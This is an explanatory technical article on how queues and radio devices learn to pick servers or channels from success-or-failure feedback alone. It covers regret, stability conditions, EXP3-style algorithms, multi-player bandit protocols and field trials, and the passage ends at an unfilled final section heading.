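# Queues that learn only from whether their own packets were served

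## The setting: queues that see only whether their own packet was served

In a queuing system, queues hold waiting work and servers carry it out. In a communication network, the work comes in packets, which are small units of data, and the queues sit in routers or radios that have to send each packet across a link or channel. Classical queuing theory mostly assumes a controller that knows how good every server is and schedules traffic accordingly. Such coordination may be impractical in a large network. When it is, the routers choose for themselves, using simple rules that respond to what worked before. A line of research that began in the mid-2010s studies what happens in these systems.

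In the now-standard version, a queue does not know the servers' success rates and gets no messages from the other queues. After each attempt, it learns only whether its own packet was served. An unserved packet returns to the queue and must be sent again. Researchers want to know how a queue can find good servers with so little information, and how much more service capacity the system needs than a centrally run one to keep its backlog from growing forever.

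The returning packets make the second problem hard. Most theory about learners who play the same game repeatedly assumes that one round has no direct effect on the next. Gaitonde and Tardos (2020), who set up the model with many competing queues in *Stability and Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems*, explain the difference with road traffic. Monday morning's jam clears before Tuesday's rush hour, however bad it was, so each morning is a new game. But over a few minutes, a delayed car stays on the road and gets in the way of the cars behind it, as an unserved packet does with later packets. Carryover is the effect that unserved packets from one time step have on later ones.

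### One time step

The model has n queues and m servers, and time moves in discrete steps. In every step the same four things happen:

1. Each queue i receives a new packet with probability λᵢ, its arrival rate, independently of everything else. The packet carries a timestamp.
2. Each queue that holds at least one packet chooses one server and sends it the oldest packet it has.
3. Each server that received anything selects one packet and attempts it. The attempt succeeds with probability μⱼ, the server's service rate.
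4. All other packets go back to their queues, whether the server tried them and failed or never selected them. Each queue learns whether its own packet cleared.

If Q packets are waiting at a queue at the start of a step, then Q + B − S are waiting at the start of the next, where B is 1 if a packet arrived and S is 1 if one cleared. Neely (2010), in *Stability and Capacity Regions for Discrete Time Queueing Networks*, updates queues in general the same way, subtracting the service on offer from the backlog, stopping at zero, and adding the new arrivals. The stop at zero means that when no queue sends a server a packet, the service it could have given in that step is lost. If three queues send packets to one server while two other servers stand idle, the system has wasted two chances to clear a packet.

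The servers in this model have no buffers, so they cannot hold packets from one step to the next. Later models give each server room for one packet, which changes how much capacity a single queue can use. Gaitonde and Tardos note that real systems return somewhat more than one bit of feedback, but with a delay, whereas queues in this model receive their one bit immediately.

The third step needs a selection rule for choosing among packets that arrive at a server together. The server may pick at random, or it may take the packet with the oldest timestamp, as Gaitonde and Tardos assume for their main result. Freund, Lykouris and Weng (2022), in *Efficient decentralized multi-agent learning in asymmetric bipartite queueing systems*, use a more flexible rule in which each queue attaches a numerical bid to its packet and the server takes the highest. Oldest-first is the special case in which the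 bid equals the packet's age. Freund and colleagues also let the success rate depend on both the queue and the server, whereas in the standard model it depends only on the server.

### What a failure can mean

A packet can be returned for two reasons, and the queue receives the same bit in both cases. The server may have selected the packet and failed to serve it, either through bad luck or because the server is bad. Or the server may have selected another queue's packet, in which case the return carries no information about the server's quality.

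If a server with μ = 0.8 selects packets at random and one rival queue sends there in half of all steps, a packet from the first queue succeeds with probability 0.8 when the rival is absent. When the rival is present, the server picks that packet only half the time, so the probability falls to 0.4. The average success rate is 0.6. The queue cannot distinguish this server from an uncontested one with μ = 0.6 using only its own record, and more data does not help. After a million attempts, the observed frequency will be very close to 0.6, which is a precise estimate of the queue's success rate but not of μ.

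The observed success rate also depends on the selection rule. Under oldest-first, a queue whose packets are always older than the rival's observes a success rate of 0.8, while a queue whose packets are always younger observes 0.4 at the same server. A server's apparent quality therefore changes with the queues' backlogs.

Whether this matters depends on what the queue does with the estimate. The 0.6 figure is the right one for deciding where to send the next packet, since an uncontested server with μ = 0.7 would be the better choice as long as the rival keeps behaving the same way. A queue that only looks after its own packets therefore doesn't need to know the true rates. But working out a schedule that all the queues could share requires the true rate of 0.8. Freund and colleagues, whose queues do try to estimate service rates, identify this interference as a source of bias and design special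 exploring periods to avoid it.

### Bandit feedback and regret

This is called bandit feedback, after the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs and plays one at a time. The gambler sees only the payoff of the machine just played. Similarly, a queue choosing among servers can find out whether a neglected server has become a good one only by sending a packet there. Such trials are called exploration. Each one risks wasting a time step on a poor server, and if the packet fails, it stays in the queue and later arrivals line up behind it.

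The usual yardstick for a learner under bandit feedback is regret: how many fewer packets the queue got through than it would have by always using the best single server, with everyone else's recorded behaviour held fixed. Over a window of w steps, let Sₜ(j) be 1 if the queue's packet would have cleared at server j in step t, and 0 otherwise, and let aₜ be the server the queue really used. Then

Regret(w) = maxⱼ Σₜ Sₜ(j) − Σₜ Sₜ(aₜ),

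with both sums running over the window. In steps when the queue is empty every Sₜ(j) is zero, so those steps add nothing.

Suppose a queue got 52 packets through in a window of 100 steps. Suppose also that a full record of the window, with every server's luck and every rival's choice written down, shows that server A would have cleared the queue's packet in 60 of those steps, server B in 45 and server C in 30. The regret is 8. The queue itself cannot do this sum, since it only ever saw its own 52 successes. What a learning algorithm offers is a mathematical guarantee that the figure will be small. (It can even be negative, when a queue switches servers at the right moments and beats every fixed choice.)

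The comparison uses recorded behaviour, which limits what regret measures. *Learning in Strategic Queuing with Geometric Recharge* (Palma Foster and Tardos, 2026) calls it a one-step counterfactual, in which each step's alternative choice starts from the history as it happened and changes nothing later. If the queue had sent to server A in all 100 steps, rivals would have lost packets there, their backlogs and packet ages would have differed, and some of them might have moved away. The 60 does not include these effects. Regret measures how well a queue did at each step in the situation it was in, not how its own choices shaped that situation.

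A no-regret learner is an algorithm whose regret, divided by the number of steps, goes to zero. Despite the name, it can still have some regret. For example, a learner with a regret of 1,000 packets after a million steps has an average regret of 0.001 packets per step, and it qualifies if that average goes to zero as the steps continue.

### When a backlog stays bounded

The system as a whole is judged by its stability. *Learning in Strategic Queuing Systems with Small Buffers* (Abel, Martín Duque and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as stable if the expected number of waiting packets stays below a constant at all times. The constant may depend on the arrival and service rates and on the number of queues and servers, but it may not grow with time.

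We can find the threshold by considering one queue with one server, where there is nothing to learn and no competition. While packets are waiting, the backlog rises by one when a packet arrives and the service fails, which has probability λ(1 − μ), and falls by one when no packet arrives and the service succeeds, which has probability μ(1 − λ). Otherwise it stays the same. The average change per step is the difference between these probabilities, λ − μ.

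If λ is below μ, the backlog is a random walk that drifts steadily towards zero. It settles into a distribution in which long backlogs are exponentially rare and the average is λ(1 − μ)/(μ − λ). With μ = 0.5, the average is 2 packets at λ = 0.4, 24.5 at λ = 0.49 and nearly 250 at λ = 0.499. All three systems are stable, but the average backlog, and with it the delay, grows without limit as λ approaches μ.

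At λ = μ, the queue no longer tends to shrink. It is as likely to shrink as to grow, but it cannot go below zero, so over time it grows unevenly. According to Gaitonde and Tardos, the expected backlog grows in proportion to the square root of time. For λ = μ = 0.5, it is roughly 56 packets after ten thousand steps and 560 after a million. If λ rises to 0.51 while μ stays at 0.5, the backlog grows linearly, reaching about 10,000 packets after a million steps.

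Definitions of stability also disagree about the borderline case. Neely compares four that are common in the networking literature. The weakest require only that the backlog divided by time goes to zero, which is true of a backlog that grows like the square root of time. The strongest requires a finite long-run average of the expected backlog, which is not true of such a backlog. Neely proves that, under mild technical conditions, all four give the same answer for every set of arrival rates except those exactly on the boundary, so the choice hardly matters for questions about capacity. Gaitonde and Tardos use "strongly stable" in a more demanding sense than Neely, requiring that the average of the backlog, of its square and of every higher power all stay bounded over time.

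### What a central controller would need

With several queues and servers, total service must exceed total arrivals for the queues to keep up, but in the bufferless model this is not enough, because a queue can send only one packet per step. Abel and colleagues give the extreme case of one queue with λ = 1/2 and any number of servers, each with μ = 1/3. The queue clears at most a third of a packet per step on average, so it falls further and further behind.

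The correct condition takes the busiest queues first. Sort the arrival rates and the service rates from largest to smallest. Gaitonde and Tardos prove that some centrally coordinated schedule keeps the system stable exactly when, for every k from 1 to n,

μ₁ + … + μₖ > λ₁ + … + λₖ.

The theorem excludes one harmless special case, in which a queue that receives a packet in every step has a server that never fails. The condition is necessary because the k busiest queues send at most k packets in any step, so they can occupy at most k servers, and even the k best servers clear no more than μ₁ + … + μₖ packets on average. If arrivals at those queues exceed that sum, their backlog grows in proportion to time under any schedule. If arrivals equal the sum, a finer argument shows that the expected backlog still grows without bound.

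For the other direction, the controller has to split the good servers fairly. Take two queues with arrival rates 0.5 and 0.4 and two servers with service rates 0.8 and 0.2. The condition holds, since 0.8 exceeds 0.5 and 1.0 exceeds 0.9. No fixed assignment works, because whichever queue gets the weak server grows without bound. Instead, the controller can pick the assignment at random in each step. With probability 0.6 the first queue gets the strong server and the second gets the weak one, and with probability 0.4 they swap. The first queue then clears a packet with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56 and the second with probability 0.44, both above their arrival rates. The queues never use the same server in the same step, so each behaves like the one-queue system with λ below μ.

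The general proof does the same with more queues. When the condition holds, a classical result on ordered lists of numbers gives a table of probabilities, with one row per queue and one column per server, in which every row and column sums to 1 and every queue's average service rate exceeds its arrival rate. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, any such table is a weighted mixture of perfect matchings, which are assignments that give each queue its own server. In each step, the controller draws one matching at random according to those weights. The schedule doesn't depend on queue lengths, but it requires knowledge of all the rates and a single random draw that every queue follows, both of which independent learners lack.

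The condition also yields a measure of spare capacity. Sentenac, Boursier and Perchet (2021), in *Decentralized Learning in Online Queuing Systems*, define the "slack" of a system as the largest number η for which

μ₁ + … + μₖ ≥ η (λ₁ + … + λₖ)

holds for every k up to the number of queues. That number is the capacity factor: how many times over the service capacity covers the minimum needed under central control. In the example with two queues the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for k = 1 and 1.0/0.9, about 1.11, for k = 2. The tightest ratio counts, so the capacity factor is 1.11. Ten extra servers with μ = 0.2 would leave it at 1.11, because two queues can never use more than two servers in the same step.

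Sentenac and colleagues also use an additive version, the margin, which is the amount by which every arrival rate could rise before the system reaches the boundary. Here the margin is 0.05, because rates of 0.55 and 0.45 would use up the full 1.0.

A central controller needs a capacity factor above 1. Independent learners generally need a larger factor, and finding it has been the field's main problem since 2020. Gaitonde and Tardos first showed that a factor above 2 is enough for no-regret queues when servers take the oldest packet first. When servers have one-packet buffers, a queue can have packets in progress at several servers at once, so the comparison with central control uses only total arrivals and total service.

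### EXP3, a learner that assumes nothing about the rewards

These capacity results cover any learner with a suitable regret guarantee. The standard choice is EXP3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) introduced it for rewards that follow no statistical law. One of the paper's motivating examples was choosing a route for packets through a network whose conditions shift.

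The algorithm keeps a positive weight wᵢ for each of the m servers, all equal to 1 at the start, and has one setting, the exploration rate γ, between 0 and 1. Each time the queue has a packet to send, it does the following:

1. Compute a probability for each server: pᵢ = (1 − γ) · wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₘ) + γ/m.
2. Draw a server at random with these probabilities and send the packet there.
3. Record the reward x, which is 1 if the packet got through and 0 if it did not.
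4. Set the estimated reward of the chosen server to x divided by the probability of having chosen it. Set the estimate for every other server to 0.
5. Multiply each server's weight by exp(γ × its estimated reward / m).

With three servers and γ = 0.1, the first draw gives each server probability 0.333. If the queue picks server A and the packet gets through, the estimated reward is 1/0.333 = 3, and A's weight becomes exp(0.1 × 3/3) = exp(0.1), about 1.105. The other two weights stay at 1. A's share of the total weight is now 1.105/3.105, or 0.356, and its new probability is 0.9 × 0.356 + 0.033, about 0.354. The other two servers drop to about 0.323 each. If the packet had failed, the estimated reward would have been 0 and every weight would have stayed the same. In EXP3 a server's weight never falls, so its probability falls only when other servers' weights grow faster.

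The method depends on the division in item 4. A queue that seldom uses a server will seldom see it succeed, so a plain count of successes would underrate that server. Dividing by the probability of picking the server corrects for this. If the queue picks a server with probability p, and that server would have cleared the packet, the estimate is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which averages to exactly 1. The estimates are therefore correct on average for every server, including those the queue did not try. A single success on a rarely used server raises its weight sharply. With γ = 0.1 and three servers, no probability falls below 0.033, and a success when the probability is close to that floor multiplies the server's weight by nearly e, about 2.7.

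The floor is also the exploration. Without it a server that began badly might drop out of sight and stay there, even if it later became the best. But exploration has a running cost, and the regret bound that Auer and colleagues prove shows both sides of it. If G is the number of packets that the best single server would have cleared, the expected regret is at most

(e − 1)γG + (m ln m)/γ.

The first term bounds the regret from continued exploration and the second the regret from learning slowly. At γ = 0.1 and m = 3 the bound is 0.17G + 33, which grows linearly with time, so an EXP3 queue with a fixed exploration rate has no guarantee that its regret per step will shrink to zero. Choosing the best γ for a run of T steps instead limits the expected regret to at most 2.63 √(T m ln m). With three servers, that is about 480 packets over ten thousand steps (4.8 per cent of the steps) and 4,800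 over a million (0.48 per cent).

The tradeoff is slow learning. In the million-step run, γ is about 0.0014, and the first success changes a server's probability by only three parts in ten thousand. Auer and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case. For any learner, some rewards force an expected regret of at least √(mT)/20.

### Why the guarantee survives other learners

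A queue's rivals are also learning, and they respond to what it did earlier, so any method that assumes each server has a fixed success rate would fail. EXP3 still works because its proof never uses such a rate. The proof bounds the total weight, W, from below and above. If some server would have cleared many packets, its estimated rewards add up and its weight becomes large, so W must be at least that large. But W grows only when the queue gets a packet through, and then by a limited amount. Both bounds can hold only if the queue's own successes come close to those the best server would have had. The argument holds for any sequence of rewards, whether chance, congestion or a hostile opponent produced them.

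The estimates are correct on average only if the outcomes available in a step do not depend on the queue's random draw in that step. The queuing model meets this condition because all queues choose at once and the servers' successes are independent coin flips. Rivals can react to all of a queue's earlier draws but not to its current one. Auer and colleagues cover this case in a section on repeated games, in which a player does not know how many opponents there are, what they did or its own payoff rule. They state that all their bounds carry over and leave the "easy but lengthy" checking to the reader.

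The guarantee is robust partly because it is weak. It compares the queue's performance with that of the best fixed server on the history that the queue's own choices helped create. If the queues have together produced a bad history, each can still have low regret on it.

### From an average to a high probability

The bound for EXP3 applies to the average over the algorithm's random draws, and an individual run can be much worse. Dividing by the probability of choosing a server makes the estimates correct on average but also makes them vary widely. If a server is chosen with a small probability p, its estimate is nearly always 0 and occasionally 1/p, so the variance can be close to 1/p. Auer and colleagues calculate that over T steps these fluctuations could raise the regret to the order of T to the power 3/4. For a million steps that is about 32,000, compared with 1,000 for the square root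 of T. This typically happens when a good server looks bad for a long time because its few trials were unlucky.

Their modified algorithm, EXP3.P, adds a bonus to every server's estimate in every step, even if the queue did not use the server. The bonus is α/(p√(mT)), where α depends on how much certainty the user wants. It is largest for the servers that the queue is least likely to choose. With three servers, a million steps and a permitted failure probability of 1 per cent, a server with p = 1/3 gains about 0.015 per step and a server with p = 0.01 about 0.5. The bonuses are large enough that, with high probability, every server's estimated total including bonuses is at least its true total. The queue therefore returns to a neglected server even if its few trials all failed. Because the bonuses shift the weights a little in every step, the rule "a failure changes nothing" holds for EXP3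 but not for EXP3.P.

With those same numbers, EXP3.P has a regret of at most about 40,000 packets in 99 runs out of 100. This greater certainty comes with a larger bound, roughly eight times the one on EXP3's average regret. The per-step bound is 4 per cent, and it too goes to zero as the run gets longer.

EXP3.P must still be given the length of the run in advance. EXP3.P.1 removes that requirement by restarting EXP3.P repeatedly, each time for twice as many steps as before. Each run gets a smaller share of the permitted failure probability, δ/((r + 1)(r + 2)) for the run of length 2ʳ, so the shares never add up to more than δ, however many runs there are. The regret after T steps is then of order √(mT ln(mT/δ)), apart from small extra terms, with probability at least 1 − δ. Gaitonde and Tardos, and later Abel and colleagues, name EXP3.P.1 as an example of a learner that satisfies their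 assumptions.

Queues need the stronger guarantee because unserved packets carry over. Proofs of stability divide time into long windows and show that a large backlog tends to shrink from one window to the next. A window in which some queue learns badly can add packets in every step, and these remain when the next window begins. The proofs still work if such windows are rare enough. They also need the guarantee to hold from whatever state the system has reached, so Palma Foster and Tardos define it as low regret with high probability over every sufficiently long period, given any history before it. An algorithm that has spent a million steps reducing one server's probability to almost zero might not satisfy this definition when that server becomes the best. Gaitonde and Tardos address this with an existing technique called freezing, which keeps all the probabilities high enough for the learner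 to recover from any starting point. They leave open whether low regret on average would be enough, because backlogs make different queues and windows depend on each other in ways that are hard to control.

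## Many learners on shared radio channels, without queues (from 2010)

The first studies of several learners competing for the same resources were about radio channels and did not include queues. Licence holders leave many of their channels idle much of the time. A cognitive radio is a device that learns which channels tend to be free and transmits there. The first models, from around 2008, had a single device facing a bandit problem with one slot machine per channel. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, credit Liu and Zhao with extending the model to several devices in 2010. In this multi-player bandit problem, devices that pick the same channel at the same time collide, and none of their messages gets through.

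There is no carryover in this problem. A failed message costs its sender one success, and the next round starts afresh.

### Total regret

M players share K channels for T rounds, with at least as many channels as players. In every round each player picks one channel. A player alone on channel k succeeds with probability μₖ, and players who collide get nothing. With the channels sorted from best to worst, the total regret is

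R(T) = T (μ₁ + … + μ_M) − the expected number of messages that get through.

The benchmark is the best assignment of players to channels, which puts the M players on the M best channels, one on each. With two players and channels of quality 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, this assignment delivers an average of 1.7 messages per round. If both players use the best channel, they deliver none, and regret grows by 1.7 per round. If one of them uses the worst channel instead of the second best, regret grows by 0.5 per round.

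The regret defined earlier for queues compares one learner with its own best fixed choice. It can disagree with total regret when a channel's quality differs between players. Suppose player 1 succeeds with probability 0.1 on channel A and never on B, while player 2 always succeeds on A and succeeds with probability 0.1 on B. If player 1 uses A and player 2 uses B, each player's own regret is zero, because moving alone would cause a collision. But swapping the channels would raise the total from 0.2 messages per round to 1, so total regret grows by 0.8 per round. Most of the results below avoid this problem by assuming that each channel is equally good for everyone.

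Even a central controller has some regret, because it has to find out which channels are best. Telling channel k apart from the M-th best takes on the order of ln T/(μ_M − μₖ)² trials, and each trial loses μ_M − μₖ messages on average. The total is therefore of order

ln T/(μ_M − μₖ), summed over the channels outside the best M.

For the three channels above and a million rounds, this comes to about 28 messages. Researchers judge decentralised methods by how close they get to this figure.

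### Seeing a collision or seeing only a zero

Under collision sensing, a player learns after each round whether its message got through and whether it collided. Without collision sensing, the player learns only whether its message got through, and a failure may mean a collision or a bad channel. In *Multi-Player Bandits Revisited*, Besson and Kaufmann (2017) call this the hardest of the feedback models they compare. The queues described earlier get the same limited feedback, as do cheap radio devices that know only whether they received an acknowledgement.

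A player can resolve the ambiguity by trying the channel repeatedly. A free channel of quality μ gives n zeros in a row with probability (1 − μ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−μn). After ln T/μ zeros, this probability is at most 1/T, and the player can safely conclude that someone else is using the channel. In a game of a million rounds, that takes about 17 rounds at μ = 0.8 and nearly 1,400 at μ = 0.01, whereas a player with collision sensing can detect a collision in one round. A player who does not know how bad the channels might be also cannot tell how long to wait.

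Players could also ignore each other and each run an algorithm designed for one player. Avner and Mannor (2014) explain in *Concurrent bandits and cognitive radio networks* that this hardly helps, because once the players have identified an attractive channel, they all go there. Besson and Kaufmann also tried having each player run UCB, a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to each channel's estimated success rate, larger for channels it has tried less often, and picks the channel with the highest total. According to the survey, these players did well on average, but in some runs their regret grew in proportion to time.

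### Random hopping until a channel is free

The earliest multi-player methods relied on an agreement made in advance. If the players have numbers, player 1 can aim for the best channel, player 2 for the second best, and so on. Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, removed the need for such numbers with an algorithm called Musical Chairs. It requires collision sensing and works as follows:

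1. For a fixed number of rounds, every player picks channels at random. It estimates each channel's quality from the rounds in which it did not collide.
2. From its share of collisions, the player works out how many players there are.
3. The player hops at random among the best channels, as many as there are players, until it has a round without a collision.
4. It stays on that channel for the rest of the game.

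The count in step 2 works because everyone chooses at random. With ten channels and four players, a given player avoids the other three with probability 0.9³, or 0.729, and so collides in about 27 per cent of rounds. The rate would be 19 per cent with three players and 34 per cent with five, so a player can work out how many there are from its collision rate over enough rounds.

With N players and T₀ rounds of exploration, Rosenski and colleagues bound the expected regret by

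T₀N + 2e²N²,

provided that every player has ranked the channels and counted the players correctly. The first term is much the larger. With ten channels, four players, a gap of just over 0.1 between the fourth and fifth best channels and a permitted failure probability of 1 per cent, their formula sets T₀ at about 170,000 rounds. Exploration can then cost up to 680,000 messages, whereas hopping costs at most 237.

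The bound does not depend on T, but it improves on the central controller less than this suggests, because it is guaranteed in only 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, players may settle on the wrong channels and lose messages for as long as the game lasts. Keeping the average regret low over long games requires a failure probability of about 1/T, and T₀ then grows with ln T. The survey therefore lists the regret as MK ln T/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the M-th best channel and the next one (this and the later bounds omit constant factors). The players must also know a lower bound on Δ in advance, and all must follow the algorithm.

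Rosenski and colleagues also have a version for players who come and go. It restarts the procedure at regular intervals on a shared clock. If at most x players enter or leave during the game, its regret is of order √(xT), apart from logarithmic factors.

### Collisions as messages

In Musical Chairs every player explores alone, although all of them are estimating the same numbers. *SIC-MMAB* (Boursier and Perchet, 2018) lets players share this work by pooling their records. It needs no separate communication channel, because players with collision sensing can send each other messages by colliding on purpose.

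The players first spread out over different channels by hopping at random. They then move through the channels in a fixed pattern, and each player works out from the times of its collisions how many others there are and what its own unique rank is. After that, they alternate between exploring and communicating. In exploration phase p, they rotate through the channels in step, so that nobody collides and each player tries every channel 2ᵖ times. In the communication phase, they take turns to report their results in binary. A player sends a 1 by moving onto the receiver's channel and causing a collision, and a 0 by staying on its own channel. After two phases, for example, a player has tried each channel six times and reports its number of successes on a channel in three bits. Five successes are 101 in binary, so the player collides, stays on its own channel, and collides again.

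All players then have the same pooled figures, and they drop or accept the same channels. When M channels have been accepted, each player keeps one of them. The regret is of order

Σ ln T/(μ_M − μₖ) + KM ln T + KM³ ln²(ln T/Δ²),

where the sum runs over the channels outside the best M. These terms are the costs of exploring, getting started and communicating. The exploration term matches that of the central controller.

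This contradicted two published lower bounds, by Liu and Zhao and by Besson and Kaufmann, under which players without a controller must have M times as much regret as players with one. Both proofs counted a collision only as a loss and overlooked the information it carries. DPE1, an algorithm that Wang and colleagues published in 2020, closed the remaining gap. One elected leader does all the exploring and tells the other players when its list of the best channels changes. The survey reports that the algorithm's regret matches the central lower bound as T grows, including the constant.

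In DPE1, however, the leader incurs all the regret from learning. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides it evenly among the players. They communicate only when their estimates have become sharper by a fixed factor since the last exchange, and they send only the change in each estimate, without the leading zeros. They also take turns on the best channels at the end. Each player's regret is then of order (K/M) ln T, compared with K ln T for DPE1, and the number of bits the players exchange grows only as ln ln T.

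These results are better in theory than in practice. The loss from communication in SIC-MMAB includes a factor of M³, which is 8,000 for twenty players, while ln T is about 14 for a million rounds. The method also requires all players to start together and stay synchronised, because a receiver has to know when a collision is a message. Boursier and Perchet described their protocol as "hacking" the model. They argued that assuming synchronised players is basically the same as allowing them to communicate, and that researchers should drop the assumption unless communication is allowed.

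### Learning from zeros alone

*Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (Lugosi and Mehrabian, 2018) gave the first guarantees for players who see only whether they succeeded, without being told whether a failure was a collision. Its first algorithm resembles Musical Chairs but changes the two steps that use collision sensing.

The first change corrects the estimates. A player's success rate on a channel understates the channel's quality, because some failures are collisions. But if every player picks channels at random, collisions reduce every channel's success rate by the same factor, (1 − 1/K)^(M−1). With K = 10 channels and M = 4 players, the factor is 0.729, so a channel of quality 0.8 shows a success rate of 0.583, and dividing by 0.729 gives 0.8 again. The correction fails once any player stops choosing at random, so a player who has finished learning keeps hopping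 at random for 24 times as long as its learning took, so that slower players can finish their estimates.

The second change is that a player hops until it has a success, because it cannot tell when it has avoided a collision. A success proves that it was alone on the channel, so it stays there.

The regret is of order MK ln T/Δ², the same as for Musical Chairs, though the players must know M and T in advance. The squared gap makes this bound much larger than the one for pooling. For ten channels, four players, a million rounds and a gap of 0.1 between the four best channels and all the others, the expression is about 55,000, compared with about 830 for the central controller. When the gap is zero, the bound places no limit on the regret. Lugosi and Mehrabian have a second algorithm for such cases, with regret of order √(T ln T) in T, but its players must know a lower bound on the quality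 of the M-th best channel. If that channel succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, a player may wait a thousand rounds for the success that shows the channel is free.

Players who cannot sense collisions can still use them to communicate, but each bit takes ln T/μ rounds, as calculated above, which can be very long if they might have to use the worst channel. Huang, Combes and Trinh (2021), in *Towards Optimal Algorithms for Multi-Player Bandits without Collision Sensing Information*, solve this by having the players first agree on one good channel and send all their bits there. On a better channel, each collision loses more messages on average, but a bit takes fewer rounds. The two effects cancel, so sending a bit loses about ln T messages whatever the channels' qualities. In the survey's account of this algorithm, exploration loses as many messages as under central control, but without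 collision information each bit loses about ln T messages instead of at most a few. Losses from communication therefore grow at least as fast as losses from exploration.

### Avoiding collisions altogether with shared randomness

In another approach, the players send no messages. They agree on a strategy beforehand and all see the same random numbers. Each player makes its own estimates of the channels and uses them to look up its move in a shared plan. The estimates will differ slightly between players, so the plan has to prevent collisions despite these differences.

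A simple plan can't do this, even for two players and three channels, A, B and C. The plan has to assign the players to the two channels that look best, one each. When B and C are nearly tied behind A, one player may think the best pair is A and B while the other thinks it is A and C. To avoid a collision, the plan must give A to the same player in both cases. The same argument applies to B and C, so every channel needs a fixed owner. But any two channels must have different owners, which is impossible with three channels and only two players.

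Bubeck and Budzinski (2020), in *Coordination without communication*, solved this smallest case by adding buffer zones to the plan. When a player's estimates fall in a buffer zone, it makes a choice that is compatible with both sides of the boundary, even if it is not the best one. The players use the shared random numbers to place the boundaries, so whatever the true qualities are, they are unlikely to lie in a buffer zone. Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke (2020), in *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit*, extended the construction to any number of players and channels. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, the players never collide during the whole game, and their regret is of order

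M K^(11/2) √(T ln T).

For ten channels, K^(11/2) is about 316,000. Even if the hidden constant is 1, the bound is better than the trivial one, which is losing every message, only after about three trillion rounds. The result shows that collisions are avoidable in principle, but its guarantee is far too weak for a real network. (Cooperating queues can also use shared randomness, for a different purpose.)

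### Channels whose quality follows no fixed law

All of these methods assume that each channel has a fixed success rate. In the harder, adversarial version, the rewards can be any sequence, as they can for EXP3, and the players' regret is measured against the best fixed set of M channels in hindsight. This looked difficult without collision information, because a long run of zero rewards can block any message. Bubeck, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, achieved regret of order T^(3/4) for two players and T^(1−1/(2M)) for M players, ignoring other factors. They conjectured that two players could not do better than T^(2/3) without collision information or shared randomness.

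Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, disproved the conjecture with a strategy whose regret is of order

M^(3/2) √(KT) ln²(KMT).

Ignoring logarithmic factors, this is only M times the regret of a central learner, and for five players and a million rounds, the part that depends on T falls from about 250,000 to 1,000.

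Gan's players also communicate by colliding, but they draw conclusions only from successes. In each test round, a common schedule selects some of the message's bits. The sender adds up these bits and either avoids or joins the receiver's channel, depending on whether the sum is odd or even. If the receiver has a success, the sender must have stayed away, so the receiver learns whether the sum is odd or even. If the receiver gets a zero, it ignores the round. After slightly more successes than the message has bits, the receiver can solve for the whole message.

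An adversary could delay a message indefinitely by setting rewards to zero, but the players lose nothing in rounds where every reward is zero. If g channels have a positive reward in a round, the players can lose at most g messages' worth of reward, and the message makes progress with probability at least g/(8MK). The expected loss per message therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the message takes. The strategy needs few messages because one player explores by changing channels every round, while the others rarely move.

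The common schedule comes from a public table that the adversary may know. One player picks a row at random and sends its number to the others, so they need no shared randomness. The players need labels, a common clock and advance knowledge of K, M and T, and the adversary must fix all rewards before the game starts. If it can react to the players' moves, regret can grow in proportion to T even for two players with collision sensing. A computer has checked the proof. The strategy is impractical because the table has on the order of T^(9/2) entries, which is 10²⁷ for a million rounds.

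### Tests with radio devices

Real devices act at different times. In the European 868 MHz band, which many Internet of Things devices use, a device may transmit at most 1 per cent of the time. Bonnefoi, Besson and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Armed Bandit Learning in IoT Networks*, studied a network of this kind, in which each device wakes up at random, sends a message and learns from whether an acknowledgement comes back. The learning devices used either UCB or Thompson sampling. Thompson sampling picks each channel with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far. Learning increased the probability of a successful transmission by up to 16 per cent, and performance was close to the best possible even when most devices were learning.

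These devices used ordinary single-player algorithms, which can fail badly when every player transmits in every round. They probably avoided this failure because they transmitted rarely. When transmissions are rare, the other devices affect each device more like steady background noise than like rivals. If twenty devices on a channel each transmit 1 per cent of the time, independently, a message avoids colliding with the other nineteen with probability 0.99¹⁹, or about 83 per cent.

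*GNU Radio Implementation of MALIN* (2019) then demonstrated learning devices on real radios in a laboratory, with one gateway and artificial interfering traffic. Learning improved the devices' success rate when the traffic was uneven across channels. In the same year, Moy and Besson reported a trial in Rennes, France, on a working network that used LoRaWAN, a long-range, low-power radio standard. According to the survey, a single device ran UCB to choose among three channels, at 868.1, 868.3 and 868.5 MHz. After 129 transmissions, it achieved twice the transmission rate of devices that chose channels at random. The trial shows that acknowledgements are enough for a device to find a good channel amid other people's traffic. Because it had only one learner, it doesn't test many learners adapting to each other.

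Ariyoshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Schwarz Information Criterion Aided MAB for Resource Allocation in Dynamic LoRa System*, ran experiments on real LoRa devices that choose their channel, transmission power and bandwidth with a variant of UCB. A statistical test that takes little computation checks for changes in the radio environment, and when it detects one, the device discards its history and starts learning again. This gave a higher success rate and better energy efficiency than the same algorithm without restarts.

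None of these devices used deliberate collisions to send messages. The survey takes the gap between theory and practice as a sign that the standard model is too simple, and singles out synchronisation as the assumption to remove. Some later theory removes it, including *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025), in which players may arrive and leave without notice, so the others have to keep testing channels they believe are occupied. When the occupant leaves, a test's chance of avoiding a collision rises from almost zero to about 18 per cent, a change the other players can detect.

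### What changes when the players are queues

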